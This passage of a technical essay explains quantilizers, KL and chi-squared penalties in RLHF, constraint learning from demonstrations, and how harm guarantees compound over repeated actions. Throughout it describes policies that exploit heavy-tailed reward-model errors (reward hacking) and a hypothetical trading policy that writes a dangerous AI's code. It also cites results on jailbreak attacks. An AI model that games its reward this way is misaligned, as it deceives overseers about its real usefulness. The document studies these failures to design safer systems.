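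That freedom disappears if every action has its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for all others. A policy's average features are then its probabilities, so only the reference itself matches the reference's average features. Any cost function is a weighted sum of these features. A new trade has a feature that no human trade shares, so good experience with human trades gives no information about its weight. If the weights must be non-negative and are otherwise limited only by the reference's average cost, we're back at the original class, where a new action has no finite multiplier.

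*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the linear assumption to language models. Its features are a reward model's internal representation of an answer, and it assumes that the reward model's error is linear in them. It limits the error's weights relative to how much the features vary across the reference model's answers. The resulting penalty measures how far an answer's features lie from the reference model's average, and counts a shift more heavily in directions where the reference model varies little. In the running example, trade size has a standard deviation of 0.289 under the reference, so the top-ten policy moves its average by about 1.7 standard deviations. If the cost is proportional to size and has a standard deviation of s, the expected cost rises by at most 1.7s. If the cost has the same standard deviation but can take any shape, the expected cost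 could rise by as much as 9.95s. Knowing the shape of the cost reduces the limit nearly sixfold, so it matters a great deal whether the features capture the harm.

### When actions can have hidden benefits

The hidden effects considered so far have mostly been harmful. Carey works out which policy has the best guaranteed overall performance when hidden benefits are also possible. A hidden benefit counts as a negative cost, so h now limits the reference's average hidden cost net of hidden benefits.

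If harms have no limit but benefits do, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee. Possible benefits weaken that guarantee, though, because they can offset harms in the reference's average cost. With q = 0.1 and h = 5, the running example has a floor of 900.5 points when benefits are impossible. Suppose instead that each action may have a hidden benefit of up to 10 points. If all 900 actions that the quantilizer discards have the full benefit, the 100 it keeps can each do 140 points of harm while the reference's average cost stays at 5. The floor then falls to 950.5 − 140 = 810.5 points.

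If harms are limited to B but benefits are unlimited, either maximising or imitating has the best guarantee. Every action the quantilizer keeps could do the full harm B without raising the reference's average cost above h, because a single discarded action could have an enormous hidden benefit. The top-ten policy therefore guarantees only 995.5 − B, while always taking action 1,000 guarantees 1,000 − B. Imitation guarantees 500.5 − 5 = 495.5, so maximising is better if B is below 504.5 points and imitation is better if B is above that. Carey proves that no policy in between can beat both.

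When neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee, because every other policy takes some action more often than the reference does and another less often. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.5 never takes action 1 and takes action 1,000 with probability 0.002. If action 1,000 has a cost of a million points and action 1 has a hidden benefit of a million, the reference's average cost is zero, but the quantilizer's is 2,000. Replacing both millions with a larger number can make the quantilizer's average cost as large as we like.

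Designers can keep costs non-negative by counting only harms, as the basic theory does, but then h has to cover all the harm the reference does, without subtracting the good. Surgeons save far more patients than they kill, so their net harm is negative, but an estimate of h would still have to include every death on the operating table. In his forum post, Carey suggested that for a fully general and autonomous task, it's most realistic to assume that both harms and benefits are unlimited, because an action's effects can spread so far. Imitation would then be the only option left. He considered it an open question whether some narrower tasks meet the conditions that favour quantilizers.

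A ceiling on harm can justify maximising even when hidden benefits are impossible. With h = 5, the most a quantilizer can guarantee by relying on the average-cost assumption is 900.5 points. Always taking action 1,000 guarantees 1,000 − B, which is higher if the ceiling B is below 99.5. A designer who is confident that no action can lose more than 50 points therefore has no reason to quantilize. I doubt many designers of capable systems could honestly be that confident.

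Other assumptions favour cutting off the top of the ranking. Suppose the designers think the highest scores are especially likely to come from mistakes in the stated goal, so that actions 991 to 1,000 may each cost up to 1,000 points on top of the other hidden costs. A quantilizer that samples from actions 901 to 1,000 picks one of these ten actions 10% of the time, so its floor drops from 900.5 to 800.5. Sampling from 891 to 990 instead gives an average score of 940.5, has the same largest density ratio of 10, and guarantees 890.5. Excluding the top ten actions raises the guarantee if their extra cost could exceed 100 points each. The ordinary quantilizer keeps them because its cost class allows the same hidden costs for high-scoring actions as for low-scoring ones.

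### Costs that a network can learn

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop ways to train AI systems from human feedback, proposed a different restriction in a discussion of quantilizers. He pointed out that the original definition doesn't lead to a practical algorithm. Finding a high-scoring action by drawing from the reference takes on the order of 1/q samples, which is impractical if q is one in a billion. Training a network to act like a quantilizer is also hard, because the guarantee covers every cost function and nobody can compute the worst one.

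Christiano suggested that the bound cover only cost functions that can be computed efficiently and learned. Developers could then train two networks together by gradient descent. One network proposes actions, and the other searches for a cost function that makes those actions look worse than the reference's. If the first network overuses a recognisable type of action, the second learns to assign it a higher cost, and the first has to use it less. Christiano noted that this resembles existing methods for learning from demonstrations. Another participant in the discussion suggested a betting game in which the second network bets on whether an action came from the AI or from the reference, which they thought would avoid the need to learn a cost function. Christiano replied that he had the same game in mind, but that it still covers only learnable cost functions.

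The restriction can bring a large gain, but it leaves some harms uncovered. Suppose the second network can't distinguish actions within a block of a hundred, so it must assign one cost to actions 1 to 100, another to 101 to 200, and so on. The reference takes each block with probability 0.1, so a policy that always takes action 1,000 appears to have a density ratio of only 10. It passes the test for k = 10 and averages 1,000 points, compared with 950.5 for the true quantilizer. If action 1,000 costs 5,000 points and all other actions cost nothing, the reference's expected cost is 5 and the policy's is 5,000, so the real multiplier is 1,000 rather than 10.

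A real network's blind spots would be less obvious. For example, it might miss a trade that looks routine but sets off a chain of defaults months later. Training could make these harms more likely, because the policy keeps whatever high-scoring behaviour the second network can't recognise as unusual. The protection offered by the restricted class therefore depends on whether the second network can recognise everything that matters about the policy's actions. Ensuring this gets harder as the policy becomes more capable.

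### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to score highly on a learned reward model, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality bounds the effect of reward errors that have a finite exponential moment. *Heavy-tailed* errors don't have one, because the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed how badly the KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

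For example, suppose that under the reference model the error exceeds any value t above 1 with probability 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that makes such errors in 1% of answers raises its average reward by about 15 points, for a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A second policy that makes errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gains about the same reward, for a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If policies make ever larger errors, and the frequency of those errors falls slightly more slowly than their size grows, average reward rises without limit while KL divergence shrinks to zero. True usefulness hardly changes, because the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model nearly all the time. Kwa and his co-authors called this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

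More encouragingly, they also proved that if the error and the true usefulness are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true usefulness without limit. This can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of true usefulness, but only mediocre answers have any error. Selecting for extreme scores then picks mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and average usefulness returns to its starting level.

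The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed. They used each of two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used one of the two to score 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Only one of these tests was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that the reward model overrated. A policy that used the best input they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The reward models were small by today's standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues concluded that independence probably fails in practice, so the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

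Stronger divergences limit such errors better. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, moving from the first policy to the second raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million, although the KL divergence falls. The RMS error under the reference is about 1.7 points, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 99 can have an average error of at most about 17 points. With a heavier tail, such as 1/t^1.5, the RMS error is infinite, so chi-squared divergence gives no limit either. The average error under the reference is still only 3 points, so a policy with a largest density ratio of 100 has an average error of at most 300 points.

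Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for errors whose tails can be heavier than exponential but fall faster than any power of t. For these errors, any fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also bounds the average reward. They also report that higher-order penalties limited reward inflation better than KL in their experiments. Open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy artificially in one set of experiments. In another, they attacked the reward model with adversarial token sequences, and the heavy tails came from the model's own weaknesses. This is some evidence that the 2024 result matters in practice. However, the theorem only caps the inflated score, and a policy within the cap can still be no more useful than the model it started from.

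KL penalties can also be too weak when the reward has strict limits and heavy tails are impossible. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, compare the density ratios that the two penalties allow. Let R be the range of the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Ignoring constant factors, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference does. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this to 1 + R/β. If R is ten times β, the figures are about 22,000 and 11. Their method needs only a small change to a standard training algorithm, and its guarantee competes with any policy that the data covers reasonably well. (They define the divergence with a factor of one half, so the top-ten policy would have a value of 49.5.)

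Chi-squared divergence suits this setting because developers can estimate a reward model's RMS error by comparing its scores with human judgements of the reference model's answers. If that error is 0.1 points, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 99 has an average error of at most 1 point. But the RMS estimate leaves out any harm that the human judges overlook, and a sample of ordinary answers may contain none of the rare errors that dominate a heavy tail.

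Whichever divergence developers choose, the result still depends on the reference policy and stated reward they start with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a penalised system gets close to the best true performance only if one of these is already good enough. If neither is, a strong penalty keeps the system near a mediocre reference policy, and a weak one lets it exploit errors in the stated reward.

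## How far do known-safe actions or demonstrations let a system exceed the reference?

A system can exceed the reference by a wide margin if its designers know that certain actions are harmless, because the cap on density ratios then applies only to the other actions. In the running example, knowing that action 900 is safe raises the best average score from 500.5 points to about 905, without allowing more harm than the reference does. Designers who don't know whether individual actions are safe may still have records of people behaving acceptably. They can use those records to justify behaviour that no human has shown, as long as harm depends only on known features.

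### One known-safe action

Let the *known-safe set*, S, be the set of actions whose cost the designers know to be zero. The guarantee then only has to cover non-negative cost functions that are zero on S. The original proof of the cap puts all the cost on a single action. This still works for any action outside S, so a policy can't make such an action more than k times as likely as the reference does. But every permitted cost function is zero on S, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often the policy takes the actions in S.

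The best policy again works down the ranking from the top, giving each unvetted action its maximum probability, k · D(a). When it reaches the best known-safe action, it gives that action all the remaining probability. If the probability runs out before that point, the policy is an ordinary quantilizer.

Suppose that k = 1 and only action 900 is known to be safe. Each of actions 901 to 1,000 gets a probability of 0.001, and action 900 gets the other 0.9. The average score is

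0.9 × 900 + 0.001 × (901 + 902 + … + 1,000) = 810 + 95.05 = 905.05.

Without a known-safe action, k = 1 allows only exact imitation, and no policy can satisfy a smaller k. With one, k can even be 0, because the system can take action 900 every time. How much the knowledge helps depends on how good the safe action is and how much harm the designers already tolerate:

| Best known-safe action | Best average score, k = 1 | Best average score, k = 10 |
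|---|---|---|
| None | 500.5 | 950.5 |
| 300 | 545.4 | 950.5 |
| 900 | 905.1 | 950.5 |
| 990 | 990.1 | 990.6 |

At k = 10, knowing that action 900 is safe doesn't raise the score, because the quantilizer already takes only actions above 900.

The reference's probability of taking the safe action doesn't affect the result. If u is the score of the best known-safe action, the policy's average is

u + k · Σ D(a) · max(U(a) − u, 0),

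as long as the probability doesn't run out first. The safe action contributes nothing to the sum, since its score is exactly u. The policy above makes action 900 about 900 times as likely as the reference does. If humans never took action 900 and took action 1 twice as often instead, the policy would still average 905.05 points.

Knowing that an action is safe can let a system exceed the limit on usefulness. In the example with a single valuable action, a policy with k = 10 could average at most 10.99 points. If the designers know that the valuable action is safe, the system can take it every time and average 1,000 points. U is then no longer a permitted cost function, because it is above zero on a safe action.

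However, the guarantee still limits how far the policy can score above the best safe action. If u is that action's score, the function max(U(a) − u, 0) is zero on every safe action, so it is still a permitted cost function. The policy's average on this function can therefore be at most k times the reference's. With action 900 safe, the reference averages 5.05 points, so each unit of k adds at most 5.05 points to the policy's score.

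It can also add as much as h points of hidden cost, where h is the upper limit on the reference's average hidden cost, because all the harm might lie in actions 901 to 1,000. If h is above 5.05, the designers get the best guarantee by taking action 900 every time. If h is 5, the quantilizer at k = 10 guarantees 900.5 points instead of 900. Few people would accept a possible 50 points of hidden harm to improve the guarantee by half a point.

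### What the designers have to know

The argument holds only if the safe action is actually safe, because the system takes it so often. If action 900 really costs 100 points, it adds 0.1 points to the reference's expected cost and 90 points to the policy's. If the designers know only that it costs at most 2 points, they have to allow for as much as 1.8 more points in the policy's expected cost.

Ordinary human behaviour gives some evidence of safety, but mostly for common actions. If the reference's average cost is at most h = 5, an action that people take half the time can have a cost of at most 10 points, while one that they take once in a thousand times could have a cost of 5,000. The actions that would most help a system exceed the reference are valuable ones that people rarely take, so evidence of their safety usually has to come from elsewhere, such as a test or an understanding of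 how the action works.

Safety can also depend on the circumstances. A trade that is harmless when made once in a calm market might do damage in a panic, or when a system makes it a thousand times. The designers need to know that the action is safe under the conditions in which the system will take it.

### From safe actions to safe demonstrations

Often nobody can certify a single action as safe, but some people's overall behaviour is acceptable. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a method for this case, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). They assume that there are one or more hidden costs, each with a hidden limit, and that a policy is safe if its expected total of each cost stays within the limit. A safe policy is therefore acceptable but not necessarily harmless. As in the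 trade-size example, each cost is linear in known features.

CoCoRL starts from demonstrations by several safe policies, such as drivers heading to different places. It doesn't require knowing what the demonstrators wanted, how many costs there are, or what the limits are. It computes each demonstrator's average features and forms the *convex hull* of these points, the set of all their weighted averages. The system may then use any policy whose average features lie in the hull.

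Any policy in the hull is safe. Costs are linear in the features, so the policy's expected cost is a weighted average of the demonstrators' costs. None of the demonstrators exceeds the limit, so the average doesn't either.

For example, suppose a trade's cost depends only on its size and on how much borrowed money it uses, both measured from 0 to 1. Trader A averages 0.8 for size and 0.2 for borrowing, while trader B averages 0.2 and 0.6. The hull is the line segment between them, and its midpoint has a size of 0.5 and borrowing of 0.4. If the hidden cost is 10 × size + 10 × borrowing, with a limit of 10, then the cost is 10 for A, 8 for B, and 9 for the midpoint.

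A system can reach the midpoint by imitating each trader half the time. But it can also get there by always making trades of size 0.5 with borrowing of 0.4, even if neither trader has ever made one.

CoCoRL excludes a policy with an average size of 0.4 and borrowing of 0.2, even though it looks safer than trader A because its trades are half the size and it borrows no more. The hidden rule could be that 2 × size + 3 × borrowing must be at least 2.2. Both traders score exactly 2.2, but the new policy scores 1.4. A firm that had promised to keep a market supplied might have a somewhat similar rule.

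Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, some set of costs makes every demonstrator safe and that policy unsafe. So no method can guarantee the safety of a larger set without a further assumption. For instance, if the designers knew that size and borrowing could only add to harm, they could allow the smaller trades too.

In practice, the designers have to estimate the average features from recordings. The number of recordings they need grows with the inverse square of the error they can tolerate. Alternatively, they can keep only the points that lie in every hull consistent with the data. This preserves the exact limits with high probability, but with few recordings there may be no such points.

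### CoCoRL in grids and in traffic

The main alternative in the experiments was *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. This method can fail even with perfect data. Suppose there are two actions, and hidden limits allow each at most half the time. The only safe policy chooses each with probability one half. A reward function makes that policy optimal only if both actions earn the same reward, but then always taking the first action is also optimal, even though that breaks a limit.

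Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 100 random 10 × 10 grids, each with 20 goal cells and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them. On average, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies and approached the best safe score as the demonstrations accumulated. None of the inverse methods learned safe policies, not even one that received the demonstrators' true rewards. An idealised imitator, which chose the best of the demonstrated policies for each new goal, did exactly as well as CoCoRL until the experimenters changed how the agent's moves worked. It then became unsafe because the old policies had different effects in the new grid.

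CoCoRL was then tested on simulated cars at a four-way intersection. The hidden limits allowed speeding in 20% of time steps, driving too close to another car in 20%, leaving the road in 10%, and collisions in 5%. A 5% collision rate would be alarming on a real road, but CoCoRL would allow it there too if the demonstrators did. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL produced policies that stayed within these limits and scored highly. After learning only from cars that turned left or right, it also drove straight ahead safely.

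In the driving experiments, however, the optimiser sometimes found no policy in the safe set, so the car stood still before the intersection and earned nothing. The idealised imitator also scored higher than CoCoRL when the task stayed the same, although it couldn't go straight when no demonstrator had done so.

CoCoRL could let the car go straight because the experimenters told it which features mattered. They had it infer limits on only four features, one for each kind of unsafe event, and left out the car's destination. If "went straight" had been a feature, it would have been zero in every demonstration, and therefore zero everywhere in the hull, so CoCoRL would never have let the car go straight. The paper says the method also works with all the features, but needs more, and more varied, demonstrations to learn that the others are safe.

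### Beating the best demonstrator

If the stated goal is linear in the same features as the costs, CoCoRL can't beat the best demonstrator. Suppose the goal is 100 × size + 50 × borrowing. Trader A scores 90 points, trader B scores 50, and every mixture scores in between. A linear function on a convex hull is highest at one of the corners, and the corners are demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best demonstration gives the same solutions as CoCoRL when rewards are linear and the task and environment don't change.

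As with the density cap, the reason is that the cost class includes the stated goal. If the hidden cost were the score itself, with a limit of 90, both traders would be safe and any policy that scored more than 90 would be unsafe. The designers have no evidence against this cost function unless they know something else about the costs.

*Inverse constraint learning*, which infers hidden limits from an expert's behaviour, can run into the same obstacle. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a version that seeks the highest-reward policy whose cost is no higher than the expert's under any permitted constraint function. This is the worst-case guarantee with k = 1 and the expert as the reference. If the reward is itself a permitted constraint function, the policy can't get more reward than the expert.

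CoCoRL can beat the demonstrators when the goal depends on something that the costs ignore. Suppose profit also depends on timing. A system could match trader A's average size and borrowing, buy just before prices rise, and earn 900 points instead of 90. CoCoRL allows this because timing isn't one of its features, so it would also allow timing based on leaked information.

In the linear case, CoCoRL provably converges if the demonstrators are optimal and their goals are drawn from the same distribution as the system's, because the demonstrations eventually include every corner of the true safe set that matters. For a safe set with 16 corners, the theorem guarantees at least a 95% chance of finding the best safe policy for a new goal after about 1,840 demonstrations. In the driving simulation, about 200 were enough for good results.

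### Learning from what experts avoid

Demonstrations can also show what is dangerous, if the designers know the demonstrator's objective. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason that when an expert passes up a way of doing a task that would better meet that objective, that way must break some hidden constraint. For example, if a driver in a hurry goes around a field, driving through the field is presumably not allowed. Their method samples routes that would have met the objective better than the expert's. It then looks for a set of unsafe places that each of these routes passes through at least once and no demonstration enters.

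Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, extend the idea to systems without a known physics model. They train a model of the physics on the expert's recordings, use it to simulate small changes to the expert's actions, and treat changes that would have earned more reward as probable violations. In four simulated mazes, the resulting policies broke the hidden constraint in 4% to 9% of time steps, compared with 14% to 21% for the main existing method, which also had data that could include unsafe behaviour. Even a planner given the true constraint broke it up to 6% of the time, because its controller clipped corners. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97%.

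Choosing the task carefully is another way to learn more from each demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects start and goal positions so that the shortest safe path is likely to run along the unknown boundary.

This kind of evidence is a poor basis for exceeding the expert on the same task. The method assumes that the expert is optimal, which implies that any policy that does better must break a constraint. It therefore can't distinguish a trading opportunity that every human missed from one that they all declined for a good reason. Chou and colleagues relax the assumption by allowing the expert to be somewhat inefficient. If an expert's route has a cost of 100 and is within 10% of optimal, only routes with a cost below about 91 are certain to be unsafe. But people may be much further than 10% from optimal on the tasks where a capable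 system would help most.

### Safe sets inside language models

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies CoCoRL's geometry to the internal representations of language models. Computing a convex hull is impractical with thousands of dimensions, so the method trains a classifier on texts labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier learns a region with flat faces, called a safety polytope. When the model's representation leaves this region while the model is answering, the method shifts the representation back towards the inside.

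This reduced the average success rate of nine attack methods at eliciting harmful answers from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, but Ministral's answers could become incoherent under many of the attacks. All three models were small, so the results may not hold for current frontier models.

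CoCoRL's guarantee doesn't apply to this method, because a fitted boundary can enclose unsafe points that resemble safe ones, whereas a hull contains only averages of behaviour that the designers have reason to consider safe. The classifiers classified 84% to 91% of the test examples correctly. Chen and colleagues say their method lacks a more rigorous theory, and that existing results on learning such regions depend on strong assumptions that are hard to verify.

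The linear assumption has some support in this setting. A follow-up paper, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), found that the learned boundary converged to just two planes, which it calls suggestive evidence that a simple linear description is enough for that classification task. This result provides little evidence about harms that the labellers didn't recognise.

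### Knowing which direction is good

A system can beat even a single demonstrator under every permitted reward if the designers know whether each feature is good or bad. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights that are never negative and add up to 1. They reverse the signs of harmful features so that more of a feature is always better.

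They describe the problem as a game. The apprentice picks a policy, and an adversary picks the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert. If μ(π) holds the policy's average features and μ_E holds the expert's, the value of the game is

v = max over π of [min over w of (w · μ(π) − w · μ_E)].

The value is never negative, because the apprentice could always do what the expert does. It is positive if some policy is better than the expert on every feature, because that policy then scores higher whatever the weights are.

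Suppose the features are profit and market stability. A cautious strategy beats the expert on stability but earns less, and a bold strategy earns more without improving stability. Using the cautious strategy 37.5% of the time and the bold one the rest of the time beats the expert on both.

| Policy | Profit | Stability | Worst-case advantage over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
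| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Bold | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The mixture is 0.15 better than the expert whatever the weights are. Matching the expert's features would give an advantage of zero. The improvement is possible because no permitted reward counts profit as a harm, so the argument that treats the stated goal as a cost function doesn't apply.

The algorithm finds such a mixture by repeated play. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights and moves weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. The final policy is to pick one of the rounds at random and follow that round's policy throughout. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

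Syed and Schapire tested this in a toy driving game with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. An earlier algorithm that matched the expert's features also had 1.1, while their new algorithm had 0.5 at the same speed. Slowing down might have prevented more collisions, but the expert would then have scored higher under a reward that counted only speed. A second expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars, and had 2.23 collisions per second. The new algorithm drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road. It drove the same way without an expert, so the useful information there came from the signs of the features.

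If the designers aren't sure whether a feature is good or bad, they can include it twice, once with each sign. Doing this for every feature makes the value of the game zero, because any departure from the expert counts as a loss under some reward. If the designers are unsure only about profit, they can still improve stability. Using the cautious strategy 75% of the time and the bold one 25% of the time keeps profit at the expert's 0.5 and raises stability to 0.8.

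The worst-case requirement also rejects some trades that most people would accept. The cautious strategy gives up 0.1 of profit for 0.4 of stability, but it fails by itself because profit might be the only thing that matters. And the signs have to be right over the whole range the system can reach. In the paperclip factory, a positive sign on output would be right for ordinary quantities but wrong for the extreme ones that only a very capable system could produce.

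## What happens to the guarantee when actions are repeated?

If a system quantilizes each of its choices separately, the harm multipliers compound, and the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful. MIRI noted in its announcement of Taylor's paper that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Designers can quantilize the whole plan instead, which preserves the guarantee but gives up most of the usefulness. Otherwise, they have to assume something about how harm builds up over time.

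### Two games

Taylor gave an example with two games. In each, the system names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that many points. The reference names numbers uniformly at random. Let q = 0.125, so the multiplier for one game is 8. A system that quantilizes each game separately picks both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. A system that quantilizes the pair picks from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5.

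Suppose all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. The reference picks such a pair one time in 64. The separate quantilizer always picks one, so its expected cost is 64 times the reference's. The joint quantilizer picks one an eighth of the time, so its expected cost is 8 times the reference's. No cost function can raise the joint quantilizer's ratio above 8, because it treats a pair as a single action and the ordinary guarantee applies.

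The separate quantilizer earns more, with an average of 1.875 points over the two games against 1.667 for the joint one, but only because it optimises harder. A joint quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same multiplier of 64 and averages about 1.882 points.

### Longer sequences

Over n separate choices, the multiplier is (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.5, a system only discards the worse half of its options each time, yet over twenty choices the multiplier is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. In the running example, this factor applies to any harm that occurs only when all twenty actions are numbered above 500, because the system produces such a sequence every time and the reference produces one about once in a million attempts.

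Quantilizing the whole plan avoids this growth but greatly lowers the average score. With k = 10, the average falls from 950.5 points for a single choice to about 614 points per choice for a sequence of twenty, 551 for a hundred and 506 for ten thousand, barely above the reference's 500.5. Good and bad choices mostly cancel out over a long sequence, so even the best tenth of sequences are only slightly better than typical ones.

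Limiting the RMS cost instead of the average cost slows the growth but doesn't stop it. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of methods for comparing random processes, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show that the average squared density ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps when the steps' ratios are independent and identically distributed. For twenty choices with q = 0.5, the multiplier on the RMS cost is 1,024. A policy that departs much less from the reference, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 per step, still has a multiplier of about 117 after a hundred steps.

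### If costs add up over time

Taylor then considered what happens if the cost of a sequence is the sum of separate, non-negative costs for its steps:

c(a₁, …, aₙ) = c₁(a₁) + … + cₙ(aₙ).

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the steps are related. If the policy's probability of taking any action at step t is at most 1/q times the reference's, the single-choice guarantee bounds the expected cost of that step by 1/q times the reference's. Adding up the steps gives

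policy's expected total cost ≤ (1/q) · reference's expected total cost.

The factor is now 2 for q = 0.5, however many choices the system makes. In the running example, a separate quantilizer with k = 10 can average 950.5 points on every choice and keep its multiplier of 10. The total harm can still grow with the number of choices. If the reference's hidden cost averages at most 5 points per choice, the total over a hundred choices could reach 500 points for the reference and 5,000 for the quantilizer.

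### Trades that spell out a program

Taylor also showed how badly the additive assumption can fail. Suppose that every minute a trading system either buys or sells one share of Google, and that the reference does each with probability 0.5. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. A policy could choose its trades so that the record is the source code of a dangerous AI.

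This policy is at most twice as likely as the reference to make each trade, so under the additive assumption it would cause at most twice the reference's expected harm. But it always releases the dangerous AI, while the reference has a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of making that sequence of trades.

Only the additivity premise fails here. The costs are non-negative, the reference is almost perfectly safe, and the policy stays within the cap at every step, but the harm comes from the complete sequence and can't be correctly divided among the individual trades. If costs were additive, every sequence and its mirror image, with purchases and sales swapped, would have the same combined cost, because together they contain both options at every minute. The reference, which trades at random, would cost half that amount on average. So if the program's sequence cost a billion points, random trading would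 cost at least half a billion on average, which contradicts the premise that it is almost perfectly safe.

Taylor pointed out that quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't write the program. This method chooses trades for their score, and high-scoring trades would spell out a dangerous AI only by an extraordinary coincidence. She thought the method was usually safe, and asked whether some assumption about costs could permit it while ruling out the policy that writes the program.

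Quantilizing each action separately can cause more ordinary problems on its own. A system that picks from the higher-scoring half every time will make twenty large trades in a row, and a market that can absorb one large trade might not absorb twenty.

### Harm that depends on a few steps at a time

One candidate for Taylor's intermediate assumption is that the cost is a sum of non-negative terms, each of which depends on at most m steps, not necessarily consecutive. Suppose also that the reference chooses each step independently, and that the policy never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, whatever happened in earlier steps.

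Take any term and the steps it depends on. The policy's probability of a particular combination of actions at those steps is a product of at most m conditional probabilities, and each of these is at most 1/q times the reference's. The combination is therefore at most q⁻ᵐ times as likely as under the reference, and so the term's expected cost is at most q⁻ᵐ times the reference's. Adding up the terms gives

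policy's expected cost ≤ q⁻ᵐ · reference's expected cost.

Setting m = 1 gives the additive result, and setting m to the length of the sequence gives the original growth. For values in between, the factor depends on m but not on the sequence's length. When q = 0.5, the factor is 4 for pairs of steps (m = 2) and 8 for triples (m = 3), even over a million trades.

Pairs already cover some important harms. A firm might break the law by buying before an announcement and selling after it, even though either trade alone would be fine. Pairs also cover harm that grows with the square of the total amount traded, because multiplying out the square gives a sum of products of two trade sizes. If an action's size is its number divided by 1,000, twenty separate choices with q = 0.5 raise this harm to about 2.2 times the reference's, below the limit of 4.

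The assumption does not cover harm that takes more than m coordinated steps. Covering a crash that happens only after twenty large trades requires m = 20, which brings back the factor of 1,048,576, and covering Taylor's program requires m to be about a million. So the assumption permits separate quantilization without accepting every policy that writes a program, but the designers have to know how many steps a serious harm might take.

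The reference's independence matters too. Suppose a human trader with a risky loan decides each day, with probability 0.5, whether to enlarge it or pay it off for good. The loan becomes dangerous only after twenty enlargements, which the human reaches once in 1,048,576 attempts. A policy that always enlarges the loan only doubles the probability of enlargement each day, but it reaches the dangerous loan every time. The harm depends only on the size of the loan at one moment, so it is additive over time. The factor still grows to 1,048,576 because each choice affects which situations the trader meets later.

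*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a bound on squared totals that doesn't need an independent reference. The paper studies whether a system can learn the rewards of individual steps from data that contains only totals. Its bound uses the ratio of how often the policy reaches each combination of state and action at each step to how often the reference does. For a sequence of H steps, the expected square of a total under the policy is at most about H³ times the largest of these ratios times the reference's expected square. For twenty steps, H³ is 8,000, so the limit for pairs is much tighter when the reference really is independent and q isn't tiny. But a bound that grows as a power of the length is still far better than one that grows exponentially.

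### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to settings in which actions change the situation. She used a *Markov decision process* (MDP) with finitely many states and actions, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each state has a known reward, from which an unknown, non-negative penalty is subtracted. The designers assume only that the reference's average penalty, with later steps discounted, is at most some amount h.

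As with a single choice, the worst case puts all the harm where the policy exceeds the reference by the largest factor, so a policy's guaranteed value is

average reward − h · (largest ratio of the policy's visits to the reference's).

Kosoy calls a policy *quantilal* if it maximises this value. For a single choice, this is the quantilizer's average score minus h/q. In an MDP, though, a policy can't simply visit the top fraction of states, because it may have to pass through worse states to reach better ones.

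For example, suppose a trader starts with a small position that earns 1 point per step. They can switch to a medium position that earns 50 or a large one that earns 100, and then keep it. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The reference trader spends 80% of the discounted time in the small position, 15% in the medium one and 5% in the large one, and has an average hidden cost of at most 5 points.

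| Policy | Average reward | Largest visit ratio | Guaranteed value |
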